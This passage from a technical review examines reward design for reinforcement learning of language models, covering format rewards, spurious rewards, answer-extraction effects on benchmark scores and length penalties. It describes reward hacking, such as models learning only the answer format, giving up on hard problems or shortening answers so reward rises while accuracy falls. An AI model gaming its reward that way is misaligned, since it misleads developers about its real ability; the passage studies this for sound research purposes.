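For equal weights, Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average update leads the policy to guessing from any starting point, as long as trying sometimes fails and the two behaviours don't always earn both rewards. In one numerical example, trying succeeds at least 90% of the time, and the policy starts by trying 45% of the time and guessing 5% of the time. Training first makes trying more common and then replaces it with guessing. The analysis holds $\rho$ fixed, so the model can't get better at solving the problem, and it includes no behaviour that reliably earns both rewards. Real training may turn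 out better because neither assumption has to hold. Still, in their experiments with language models, a lower auxiliary weight delayed the collapse without preventing it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another.

Whether giving up counts as reward hacking depends on what the designer values. Suppose the designer values a correct answer at $w_P$ and a short one at $w_A$. Then guessing is a mistake only if $\rho w_P > w_A$. For a problem the model almost never solves, the designer may be better off with a quick wrong answer than a slow one.

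### What Skalse and colleagues proved

How rare are safe substitutes for a true reward? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward. Otherwise the pair is *unhackable*, and improving a policy by one reward can never make it worse by the other. The tidy and the more accurate policy show that accuracy and the composite reward above are hackable.

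Some simplified rewards pass the test. Suppose a robot can clean or skip each of three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning only the attic and the bedroom passes. A reward for cleaning only the attic fails because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms, even though cleaning two rooms is better.

Their main theorem is that if a set of policies contains an open set, any two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable on the set are also equivalent on it. A reward is trivial if it gives all the policies the same score, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank the policies in the same order. Roughly, a set contains an open set if it includes at least one policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are slightly different. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, rewards that depend only on the current state and action,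 and policies that choose by the current state alone. It makes no assumption about how actions change the state.

The proof uses the fact that expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two linear functions order every small change the same way, they must rank everything the same way. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because these sets also contain open sets. Potential-based shaping passes the test because it gives an equivalent reward.

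For a finite set of policies, by contrast, there is always a non-trivial, unhackable reward that is not equivalent to the true one, as long as the policies don't all behave alike. With a format bonus, for example, any weight below 1 is safe when there is one problem and each policy gives one fixed response. With fixed responses to 1,000 problems, the weight can be at most 0.001, or formatting all the responses could outweigh one lost correct answer. If policies can choose responses with any probability and formatting can vary separately from correctness, no positive weight is safe.

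A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so it can't set all their probabilities independently. Its set of policies may therefore contain no open set, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply. The reversal in the table still occurs if the model can reach both policies.

Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable reward doesn't always lead to hacking. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward, the sum of accuracy and format, is hackable with respect to accuracy, yet the model's accuracy rose fivefold. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) considers the test far too restrictive and argues that a definition of reward hacking should set a threshold for the true reward. For a composite reward, a sensible threshold would be the accuracy achieved by training on the outcome reward alone.

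### Paying for the work that is easy to measure

Economists studied a similar problem in the design of wages. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), the leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and writing. In the model, a worker divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one it can't. The best rate of pay for the measured task is

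$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}.$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. The $C$ terms describe how the worker's cost rises with effort, and $C_{12}$ is positive if effort on one task makes the other more costly. The denominator accounts for the worker's dislike of risk, $r$, and the noise in the measurement, $\sigma^2$. Without risk or noise, if $B_1 = 1$, $B_2 = 2$ and $C_{12}/C_{22} = 0.4$, the best rate is 0.2, below the measured task's value of 1. If effort on one task instead makes the other less costly, $C_{12}$ is negative and the best rate in this example rises above 1.

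In the extreme case, the best contract has no incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom show this for a building contractor whose unmeasured care is essential to the job and conflicts directly with finishing on time.

The analogy with a trained model holds best when behaviours compete for something limited. With a length penalty, tokens used to check an answer reduce the reward, so a larger penalty can reduce checking. When behaviours help each other, as when tags let the extractor find a correct answer, rewarding one can support the other.

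A model differs from a worker in other ways. Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem arises because some work can't be measured, whereas a composite reward usually measures correctness well but the model earns that reward too rarely. Their fixed wage works because people will do some work without extra pay, but under GRPO a fixed reward makes every advantage zero, so the model learns nothing. A worker also divides effort in the most rewarding way, while Wang's agents settled on behaviour that earned far less total reward than completing the tasks would have.

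Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the economic model directly to AI and conclude that any optimised agent will neglect qualities its evaluation doesn't cover. They assume that the agent has limited effort and behaves as if it divided that effort optimally. Limited effort is a reasonable assumption for long reasoning under a token limit, but less so for a few formatting tags. Assuming optimal division leaves out training that gets stuck before reaching the optimum, which is the main danger when one policy could do well on both the added term and the target skill.

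Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice on designing jobs carries over more easily. They recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that strong incentives for the first set don't draw effort away from the second. *Segmentation before Answering* makes a similar separation by teaching the model its output format from worked examples before reinforcement learning starts.

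## Format rewards, in training and in the test score

Teams that don't teach the output format from worked examples usually reward it during reinforcement learning. A format reward helps most when the model can't use a tool or deliver an answer without the right format, but a badly chosen one does harm. The effect of a format reward is also hard to measure, because benchmark scoring programs look for the answer in particular places. A model that learns where to put its answers can score higher even if the answers are no better.

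### Simple checks, quickly learned

Most format checks only count strings. In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on maths problems using 13 or 35 prompt templates, many with their own format reward. One common template asks for the reasoning in one pair of tags and the answer in another. The format check gives 0.25 for each of the four tags that occurs exactly once. It ignores their order because the models get the order right anyway. Under another template, a response earns the full format score if it contains the phrase "The final answer is:" exactly once. A response with nonsense between the tags can still earn the full format score.

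Models learn such formats quickly. In Open-Reasoner-Zero, an early open project from 2025, the model took about 60 steps, and the sharp rise in *ToolRL* came within 30 steps.

Sometimes a model learns only the format. Verma (2026) describes a run in which the format reward reached 1.0 while accuracy stayed at zero. If those are the only two terms, every response in a group earns the same reward, so the model learns nothing more until it happens to solve a problem.

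### Where a format reward helps

A search agent depends on correct formatting much more than a model that only has to box its answer does. The agent writes a query between search tags, and a program runs the query and inserts the results for the agent to read before it continues. If a tag is malformed, the program doesn't run the search.

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, tested whether paying for the format helps. They define their reward case by case, but it amounts to a weighted sum,

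$$R = (1-\lambda)\,O + \lambda F,$$

where $O$ is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and $F$ is 1 if the whole rollout follows the format. They set $\lambda$ to 0.2 for models with 3 and 14 billion parameters and to 0.4 for those with 7 billion. They trained base models, which have only learned to predict text, and instruction-tuned models, which have also learned to follow requests. The table gives average accuracy in percent over seven question-answering datasets, first with the outcome reward alone and then with the format reward added.

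| Model | Trained with PPO | Trained with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 30.3 → 38.9 | 31.2 → 38.2 |
| 3B instruction-tuned | 32.5 → 33.4 | 33.6 → 31.9 |
| 7B base | 43.1 → 43.4 | 35.0 → 42.0 |
| 7B instruction-tuned | 38.5 → 37.0 | 39.6 → 37.8 |
| 14B base | 47.9 → 45.9 | 46.2 → 49.1 |
| 14B instruction-tuned | 43.3 → 45.6 | 44.6 → 47.1 |

The format reward helped base models more than instruction-tuned ones, as Jin and colleagues conclude. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.0 points for base models and 0.1 for instruction-tuned ones. This fits their explanation that base models are poor at following the instructions for calling a search engine, so they have more to gain from a reward for doing it properly. But the paper's claim that the reward "consistently" improves performance is too strong, since accuracy fell in four of the twelve comparisons.

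The small base model's gains also came mostly on questions that need several searches. With PPO, its accuracy rose from 8.8% to 32.3% on Bamboogle, a set of such questions, and from 40.6% to 42.8% on the simpler Natural Questions. If the reward had only taught the model to put its answers in the right tags, accuracy on the simpler questions should have risen about as much. More likely, the model learned to use its search tool, in which case the format reward helped it learn the target skill.

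In tests with the 7B base model, a larger format-reward weight $\lambda$ made training converge faster. A very small weight had little effect, and a very large one lowered the final accuracy, which Jin and colleagues attributed to overfitting to the format.

The search agent in a later paper, *CAS* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2026), has nearly the same reward as the weighted sum, although its format reward appears to treat correct and wrong answers less evenly. A correct answer loses 0.2 if its format is invalid. A wrong answer gains 0.2 for a fully valid format, or 0.1 if it at least has the answer tags. Zhu and colleagues intend the deduction to prevent reward hacking and the bonus to guide the model while its answers are still wrong.

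| Rollout | Weighted sum, $\lambda = 0.2$ | *CAS* |
|---|---|---|
| correct, valid format | 1 | 1 |
| correct, invalid format | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| wrong, valid format | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| wrong, invalid format, but with answer tags | 0 | 0.1 |
| wrong, without answer tags | 0 | 0 |

The 0.2 has the same effect in GRPO whether the designer thinks of it as a bonus or a penalty. When every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards still differ only by format, now with three levels instead of two. *CAS* reached 40.1% on the same seven datasets with the 3B instruction-tuned model, compared with 33.6% for an agent trained on outcomes alone. But it also adjusts how many retrieved documents the model sees and gives low-confidence rollouts less weight in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format reward.

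### A rule that was too strict

Lu and colleagues also tried giving the format point only if the model wrote fewer than 70 characters after its final boxed answer, to stop it from running on into gibberish. But the rule could make training collapse early, and it left the models much worse at maths. The researchers found that simple additive checks often worked best, and they advise against complicated format conditions.

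They don't explain why this rule did so much damage, but the size of the reward suggests one reason. Accuracy and format are each worth up to 1 point. If a model boxes a correct answer and then adds two sentences to check it, it loses the format point and scores 1, the same as a wrong answer that stops at the box. A model can satisfy the tag check without changing its reasoning, whereas this rule restricts what it may do after its first attempt at an answer.

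Removing the format rewards altogether was no better. With the same mixture of templates and a reward for accuracy alone, the model largely ignored the instructions and wrote free-form solutions. It was less accurate than the model with format rewards throughout, and training collapsed at around 1,500 steps, while the full method kept improving past 2,000. The format rewards here were meant to make the model reason in varied ways, for instance by adding a separate section that checks the work, a benefit unrelated to making answers easier to extract.

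### Higher maths scores from rewards that ignore correctness

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model is rewarded only for format. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model that many researchers use as a starting point, on maths problems. Only the reward, always 0 or 1, differed between runs. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table shows how that score changed after 300 steps.

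| Reward | What earns the point | Change on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| ground truth | the correct answer | +29.1 points |
| majority vote | the commonest of 64 answers sampled before training | +27.1 |
| incorrect label | a particular wrong answer that the model tends to give | +24.1 |
| random | a coin flip | +21.4 |
| format | any answer in a box, right or wrong | +13.8 |

Maths models conventionally mark a final answer with the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`. Rewarding the use of this command alone gave nearly half the gain of rewarding correct answers, but random rewards gave a larger gain than this format reward.

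These gains mostly did not carry over to other model families. Llama and OLMo models usually stayed flat or got worse when trained on the random, incorrect or format rewards. The gains were also much smaller on AIME 2025, a competition whose problems appeared after the models' training cutoff. On that test, the rewards other than ground truth changed the Qwen model's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and ground truth was clearly better.

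So a maths score can rise under a reward that carries no information about correctness. Researchers have offered three main explanations, which apply to the format reward to different degrees.

#### An existing habit becomes more common

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions. It could not run the code, so it predicted the output. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. During training, the share with code rose to about 90% or more under every kind of reward. Under the ground-truth reward, it later fell as the model got better at reasoning in words.

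The figures for the format run show how much this switch contributed. Of the 175 problems that the model had first tackled in words, it was tackling 152 with code by step 150, and its accuracy on them had gone from 23.7% to 78.3%. That is 83 more correct answers, out of a net gain of 110 on the whole test. (Accuracy stood at 71.4% at that point. The smaller gain at step 300 implies about 63%, so the model seems to have lost some of the improvement as training went on.)

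Shao and colleagues then changed the reward so that a boxed answer earned the point only if the solution didn't contain the word "python". With this restriction, the format reward no longer improved the model, but a reward for correct answers still did. They also got much of the improvement without training by making every solution begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%.

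This is good evidence that the format run's gain came from the habit of writing code. It is less clear why rewarding boxed answers would encourage code. Perhaps solutions with code ended in a boxed answer more often, which would have given them positive advantages on average. OLMo2-7B-SFT, by contrast, writes code in 98% of its solutions but is more accurate without it. The format reward alone made that model worse, and adding the ban on Python turned the loss into a gain of 8.9 points.

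#### The model has seen the test

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen's exact-completion rate fell to zero on a benchmark from May 2025, which is newer than the model. Much of MATH-500 was evidently in Qwen's training data.

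Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions, which no model could have memorised, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on sets of expressions that took 5 and 10 steps to evaluate. Because the answers have long decimal expansions, the reward gave partial credit for coming close. Accurate rewards improved the model steadily, until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable improvements, which faded on the longer problems and which the researchers attribute to learning the format. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

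On their account, the model had already memorised many MATH-500 answers but was unlikely to write them in the expected format until training corrected this. They also found that Qwen's base models did much worse with the official chat template, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model up to its untrained performance without the template.

The arithmetic test doesn't fully rule out the first explanation. A habit of setting up competition problems as code might not help with evaluating a long expression, so the habit's absence on the arithmetic test is weak evidence that it had no effect on MATH-500. Habit and memory could also both contribute, if writing code helps the model recall solutions it has seen. Shao and colleagues report that the model kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which recall alone wouldn't explain, but that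 it stopped using code when they retold the problems as different stories.

#### A side effect of clipping

The third explanation concerns GRPO's limit on how far one update can move the policy. In a typical setting, an update stops pushing a token up once its probability exceeds 1.2 times the old value. A token with probability 0.05 reaches that limit at 0.06. A token with probability 0.85 would reach it at 1.02, which is impossible, so the limit never restrains it. Random rewards push every token up and down equally often, so without the limit these pushes would cancel on average. The limit removes some of the upward pushes on rare tokens but not on common ones, so the model drifts towards what it already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math is writing code.

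When Shao and colleagues disabled this limit, known as clipping, random rewards no longer increased accuracy or the use of code in the same way. Results from repeated runs without clipping rose or fell by chance. They left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of the paper, but made clipping their main explanation in the February 2026 revision.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derive an upper bound on the size of the clipping effect and conclude that the effect is too weak to act as a learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes the model's outputs less varied, but this alone doesn't make them more accurate. They also got similar gains from random rewards with Llama and QwQ models, so they don't think a contaminated test for one model family can fully explain the gains.

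Clipping matters most for the random reward, which doesn't depend on what the model writes. A format reward is given for boxed answers, so it can change the model even without clipping.

#### Where the dispute stands

The question was still open in October 2026. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of training with unreliable rewards, notes that the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. It finds that they agree that a strong enough tendency in the starting model can outweigh what the reward should teach, and that almost any reward can look useful on a benchmark older than the model.

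*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment in which strings of random tokens replaced the problems in the prompts, and the rewards were also random. For OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the outcome depended sharply on whether the tokens followed a short instruction to solve the maths problem and put the answer on a marked line. So the instruction alone, including its description of the answer format, can bring out useful behaviour that random updates then reinforce. The proposed explanation is that the outcome depends on the starting model, the information in its input and the changes that training can reach from there.

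Changing the prompt can raise a model's score substantially even without training. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to their experiments, Shao's group found a prompt irrelevant to maths that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the standard prompt. Training with their format reward had added 13.8 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven reinforcement learning papers, including one by Shao's group, in a 2025 essay. Most of the papers reported lower scores for the untrained models than the official ones, which makes any later improvement look bigger.

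### Learning a format and becoming readable

After training with a format reward, a higher score may mean that the model answers better or only that the answer extractor can read more of its answers. Suppose an extractor reads only boxed answers, and a model boxes right and wrong answers equally often. Then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = \text{share of answers right} \times \text{share of answers boxed}.$$

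| Model | Right | Boxed | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| able, before training | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| able, after training | 60% | 95% | 57% |
| weak, before training | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |
| weak, after training | 5% | 95% | 4.8% |

Both models have learned to use the box. The weak model has learned little else, like the one in Verma's run. The able model gains 39 points because it could already solve the problems and the extractor can now find its answers. This can be useful, since software that reads only the box can now use those answers, but someone reading the full responses would notice no improvement.

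The Qwen model's switch to code is a different case because it changed the answers themselves, so the score would have risen even with a perfect extractor. The model may have been able to use code before training, but it wasn't doing so on many problems.

### How much of a gain is format?

Researchers often train a model on maths and report improvement on general multiple-choice tests as a sign that the skill transfers. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much of this improvement comes from the extractor. Lyu took publicly released pairs of models, each a base model and its version after reinforcement learning, and had both answer the same questions. Lyu then scored the stored outputs twice, once with extractors copied from public code and once with a single fixed extractor that accepts an answer in a box or stated in the text, for instance after "the answer is". If the fixed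 extractor finds no answer, it counts the question as wrong for either model.

The *reported gain* $g_{\text{rep}}$ is the trained model's accuracy minus the base model's according to one of the public extractors, and $g_{\text{fix}}$ is the same difference according to the fixed one. The format share is the part of the reported gain that disappears:

$$\text{format share} = \frac{g_{\text{rep}} - g_{\text{fix}}}{g_{\text{rep}}}.$$

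On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a school science test, Qwen2.5-7B gains 30.6 points from training when the answer extractor reads only boxed answers, but 9.8 points when the extractor is fixed. The difference of 20.8 points, or 68% of the larger gain, comes from format. For example, on a question about a runner's average speed, the model correctly chooses option B both before and after training. Before training it gives the answer in an ordinary sentence instead of a box, so the box-only extractor marks it wrong.

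Other extractors disagree even more about the same 500 pairs of answers.

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain on ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | last box only | +30.6 points |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | last box only | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | box, then stated answers | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | a line reading "Answer: X" | −1.8 |

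Even 9.8 is probably too high. The base model sometimes wrote out its chosen option on a separate line, which the fixed extractor misses and the Qwen2.5-Math one catches. Independent readers checked the answers to 80 of these questions and found both models right 90% of the time. The negative figure is too low, because simple-evals looks for a line that Lyu didn't prompt the models to write. Across all the models, benchmarks and prompts, the highest and lowest gains from public extractors on identical outputs differed by a median of 15 points.

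#### The pooled result

The main result covers four pairs of 7B models trained on maths, three multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge) and two prompts, one of which asks for a boxed letter. Lyu kept the 46 comparisons in which the reported gain was clearly positive and the fixed extractor could get answers from enough of both models' outputs. The average gain was 22.5 points as reported and 4.0 with the fixed extractor. The format share, calculated from total gains across the comparisons, is 82%.

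The cause is that the base models stated most of their answers in ordinary text, outside a box. Among outputs on these tests with an answer the fixed extractor could read, 26.6% of the base models' contained a box, compared with 58.3% of the trained models'. Asking for a box narrows this difference but does not close it, so the format share was 79% with the prompt that asked for one and 86% with the prompt that did not.

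On ordinary maths problems, including those in MATH-500, both kinds of model boxed nearly all of their readable answers, and the format gain from box-only extractors was close to zero. Missing boxes are therefore less likely to explain the 13.8 points that Shao's group got from a format reward, although the two experiments weren't identical.

Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so its rules might favour the result. As a check, two language models read 2,720 of the responses without being told which model had written them or what the right answer was, and a third settled their disagreements. The format share was 77% by their reading. They found answers in about a tenth of the responses where the fixed extractor had found none, and those answers were more often right for the trained models. The sample is too small to tell whether 77% and 82% really differ, and no person has read the responses.

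The choice of comparisons also affects the share, because selecting for a large reported gain tends to favor comparisons that the extractor inflated. The share falls to 75% across all readable comparisons with a non-zero reported gain.

#### Limits of the finding

The 82% applies to gains that Lyu measured, not to those the models' developers published. Lyu wrote the prompts and applied some extractors to benchmarks that the extractors' own code doesn't use them for. Nearly all of the pooled gain comes from extractors that look for a boxed answer first. For the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, which also searches the text, the share was 56%. Published results could have the same problem, because at least 13 of 17 results on such benchmarks from recent releases came from a program that extracted answers from generated text.

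The format share of the gain can depend heavily on the prompt. In a pilot on one pair of models, a new system prompt lowered the share to 31%, compared with 88% and 86% for the same pair and benchmark in the main study. With the new prompt, 45% of the base model's outputs contained no answer that the fixed extractor could read. Most of the rest of the gain came from the trained model stating an answer at all, which the format share doesn't count.

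The fixed extractor can also fail. In a small pilot with Llama-3.1-8B, the trained model put answers where the extractor does not search, and the measured score fell by 19 points. Among the answers that could be extracted, the trained model was about as accurate as the base model.

The result also disappeared in the one larger pair with enough gains to analyse, Qwen2.5-32B before and after training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The format share was 2.1%, with a 95% interval from −18.5% to 19.9%, so nearly all of the reported gain remained with the fixed extractor. Before generating these outputs, Lyu had declared that a share below 40% would restrict the finding to models of 7B and smaller. The explanation in terms of boxes fits this case too. The 32B base model already used a box in 99.2% of its outputs when asked for one, and the trained model used one in only 14.8% when not asked, so there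 was little difference in format that could be scored as skill. But this pair differs from the others in training recipe as well as size, so it can't show which is responsible.

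## Charges for length and tool use

A model can usually earn a format reward by adding a few tokens, but it has to do less to lower a charge for tokens or tool calls. It may cut waste, such as a third check of the same sum, or it may drop work that the task needs. Both lower the charge by the same amount per token, but the effect on accuracy depends on how much the dropped work contributed.

### When extra effort pays

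Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each unit of effort, a token or a tool call, costs $\lambda$. An attempt that takes $n$ units and succeeds with probability $p$ earns $p - \lambda n$ on average. If $c$ extra units raise the chance of success by $\Delta p$, they pay for themselves only when

$$\Delta p > \lambda c.$$

Suppose a correct answer to a hard problem earns a reward of 1, and each token subtracts 0.0001. A 500-token attempt succeeds 5% of the time and a 2,500-token attempt 20% of the time. The short attempt earns 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.00 on average, and the long one earns 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05. The short attempt has the higher average reward, although it solves the problem a quarter as often, because the long attempt's extra 2,000 tokens add 0.20 to the penalty and only 0.15 to the average reward for correctness. An empty response would also earn 0.00, so neither attempt improves on not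 trying.

If the designer charges only correct answers, the average reward becomes $p(1-\lambda n)$, which is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the short attempt and 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15 for the long one. To match the short attempt's reward, the long attempt needs a success rate 0.95/0.75, or about 1.27, times as high. If the short attempt succeeds 5% of the time, the long one needs to succeed about 6.3% of the time, compared with 25% under the plain charge.

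The table adds an easy and a medium problem. Each pair of rewards gives the short attempt first.

| Problem | Success, 500 tokens | Success, 2,500 tokens | Every answer charged | Only correct answers charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | 90% | 92% | 0.85, 0.67 | 0.855, 0.69 |
| medium | 40% | 80% | 0.35, 0.55 | 0.38, 0.60 |
| hard | 5% | 20% | 0.00, −0.05 | 0.0475, 0.15 |

When the token penalty applies to every answer, the short attempt earns the higher reward on both the easy and the hard problem. The model loses two percentage points of accuracy on the easy problem, but three quarters of its successes on the hard one. A uniform penalty therefore reduces success on hard tasks first, because each percentage point of success on them takes many tokens.

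GRPO adds to this pressure because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. When every answer in a group is wrong, which happens most often on hard problems, this division amplifies a penalty that applies to all answers. Penalizing only correct answers moves the amplified pressure to groups where every answer is correct, which are most common on easy problems.

Even a charge applied only to correct answers can be too high. At 0.0001 per token, a correct answer of 10,000 tokens loses its entire reward of 1. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) warns that a very high charge can push the reward for long correct answers towards zero, and that accuracy collapses once answers become shorter than the model needs.

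### Other ways to charge for length

A *hard limit* cuts off any answer that reaches a set length and scores it as wrong. Below the limit, length does not affect the reward.

Gentler penalties, like the one in *ToolSciVer*, apply only above a threshold. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained agents to refuse unsafe tasks, with no penalty for the first 400 tokens of a turn and a 1-point penalty for every further 400. After training, one of their models used about a quarter as many tokens per turn, and its completion rate on harmless tasks rose from 44% to 85%. Other parts of the training may explain the higher completion rate.

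Some rewards compare an answer with the rest of its group. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, set out the formula behind Kimi k1.5, an earlier Moonshot model. A correct answer of length $\ell$ earns an extra

$$0.5 - \frac{\ell - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}},$$

which is +0.5 for the shortest answer in the group and −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer gets this score only if it is negative, so it can lose points for length but never gains any for brevity. Lengths of 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020 tokens earn the same scores as lengths of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, so the pressure to shorten doesn't ease as answers become similar.

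Liu, Zhou and colleagues propose a *step bonus* instead. A correct answer earns one point whatever its length, plus 0.5 if it is shorter than a target length.

Another way to shorten answers is to change which ones the model learns from. *Sample More to Think Less* (Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues, 2025) introduces Group Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO), in which the model might write 24 answers to a problem but learn from only the 8 shortest. GFPO calculates advantages among those 8. If the only correct answer is a long one, the filter discards it. This is most likely on hard problems, so one version of GFPO keeps more answers for them.

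### Accuracy before and after

Three studies show how much the results vary. Liu, Zhou and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used the same model and a 7-billion-parameter relative. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B under several length rewards to find out why some runs collapse. The table covers two benchmarks, MATH and the harder AIME. Lee, Lee and colleagues used AIME 2025, and the other two studies used AIME 2024.

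| Study | Charge | Tokens per MATH answer | MATH accuracy, % | AIME accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 1.5B | limit of 8,192 tokens | 5,042 → 1,795 | 83.9 → 81.8 | 28.9 → 24.8 |
| same | limit of 4,096 tokens | 5,042 → 1,054 | 83.9 → 77.7 | 28.9 → 19.2 |
| same | comparison within the group | 5,042 → 1,135 | 83.9 → 78.1 | 28.9 → 28.1 |
| same | step bonus below 8,192 tokens | 5,042 → 2,736 | 83.9 → 85.6 | 28.9 → 31.5 |
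| *DLER*, 1.5B | limit of 4,000 tokens | 5,500 → 1,652 | 84.3 → 87.0 | 29.8 → 34.4 |
| *DLER*, 7B | limit of 4,000 tokens | 3,999 → 1,634 | 93.6 → 94.2 | 55.4 → 55.6 |
| Lee and colleagues, 1.7B | per token, after 400 steps | 5,553 → 3,279 | 88.8 → 86.8 | 30.0 → 30.0 |
| same | per token, after 1,200 steps | 5,553 → 561 | 88.8 → 68.0 | 30.0 → 0.0 |
| same | correct answers only, after 1,200 steps | 5,553 → 2,255 | 88.8 → 84.4 | 30.0 → 10.0 |

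The first two rows fit the break-even rule. Under the tighter limit, the model lost a third of its successes on AIME but only 7% of those on MATH. Over 75% of the responses on AIME exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH, so the same limit can rule out most attempts at a hard problem while hardly affecting an easy one.

In the third row, performance drops on the easier benchmark instead. The reward in this run compared each answer's length with the group's average and penalized only correct answers. The length signal was therefore strong in groups full of correct answers and absent in groups with none. Early in this kind of training, accuracy fell while the total reward rose. Liu, Zhou and colleagues call this reward hacking and say that the model wrote overly short answers, particularly to simpler questions.

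#### The same limit with a better optimiser

*DLER* reports that AIME accuracy rose by 4.6 points under nearly the same limit, whereas Liu, Zhou and colleagues saw it fall by 9.7. Both studies trained the same 1.5B model on the same collection of problems. *DLER* attributes such losses to the training algorithm rather than to the limit.

At the start, all 16 attempts failed on nearly half of the training problems, mainly because they ran past the limit. *DLER* discards these problems, and those on which every attempt succeeds, and samples others. It also divides rewards by their spread across the whole batch instead of within each group, and lets rare tokens gain more probability in one update. The batch-wide division alone improved the 7B model's AIME accuracy by around 3% over ordinary GRPO, with answers of about the same length. When no problems were discarded, answers settled at about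 2,000 tokens even though the limit was 4,000, because easy problems dominated the training.

This is good evidence that a length limit need not reduce accuracy. The contrast with the earlier study suggests that the algorithm matters a lot, but it may not explain the whole 14-point gap, because the two studies may have differed in other settings too.

#### How a working penalty collapsed

The plain charge that Lee and colleagues tested was $0.3\ell/L$, with $L$ = 8,192 tokens. It looked successful after 400 steps. The model's answers to MATH problems were 41% shorter, and its accuracy on MATH-Hard, a set of 1,324 harder problems, had risen slightly, from 76.4% to 77.8%. By step 1,200, MATH-Hard accuracy had fallen to 40.2%, and the model solved none of the 30 AIME problems.

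The price by itself doesn't explain the whole collapse. It comes to about 0.000037 per token. At step 400 the model would therefore earn about 0.87 − 0.12 = 0.75 per MATH problem, and the collapsed model about 0.68 − 0.02 = 0.66. So training seems to have ended at a policy that was worse even by its own reward. (These figures are approximate, because the reward counted only reasoning tokens and the lengths are averages for whole answers on the test.)

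Lee and colleagues blame GRPO's normalisation. They say it steadily favours shorter wrong answers in mixed groups, and that advantages in all-wrong groups grow without bound as the lengths become similar. The second claim can't be right for a fixed group size, since no advantage in a group of 16 can exceed about 3.9. But the pressure to shorten answers doesn't weaken even when they differ by only a few tokens, and this may be enough to make the model's answers shorter than the best length.

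Penalizing length only on correct answers helped in one run and failed in another that differed only in its random seed. The second run ended at 59.6% on MATH with 591 tokens per answer. Even the stable run lost two thirds of its AIME successes, though it started with only nine. Lee and colleagues report that very small length terms on wrong answers always led to collapse, but these runs are hard to interpret because the formula printed for them penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones.

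*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) supports applying the length reward only to correct answers. With everything else equal, a 1.5B model trained this way ended up both more accurate and more concise.

#### Selecting short answers

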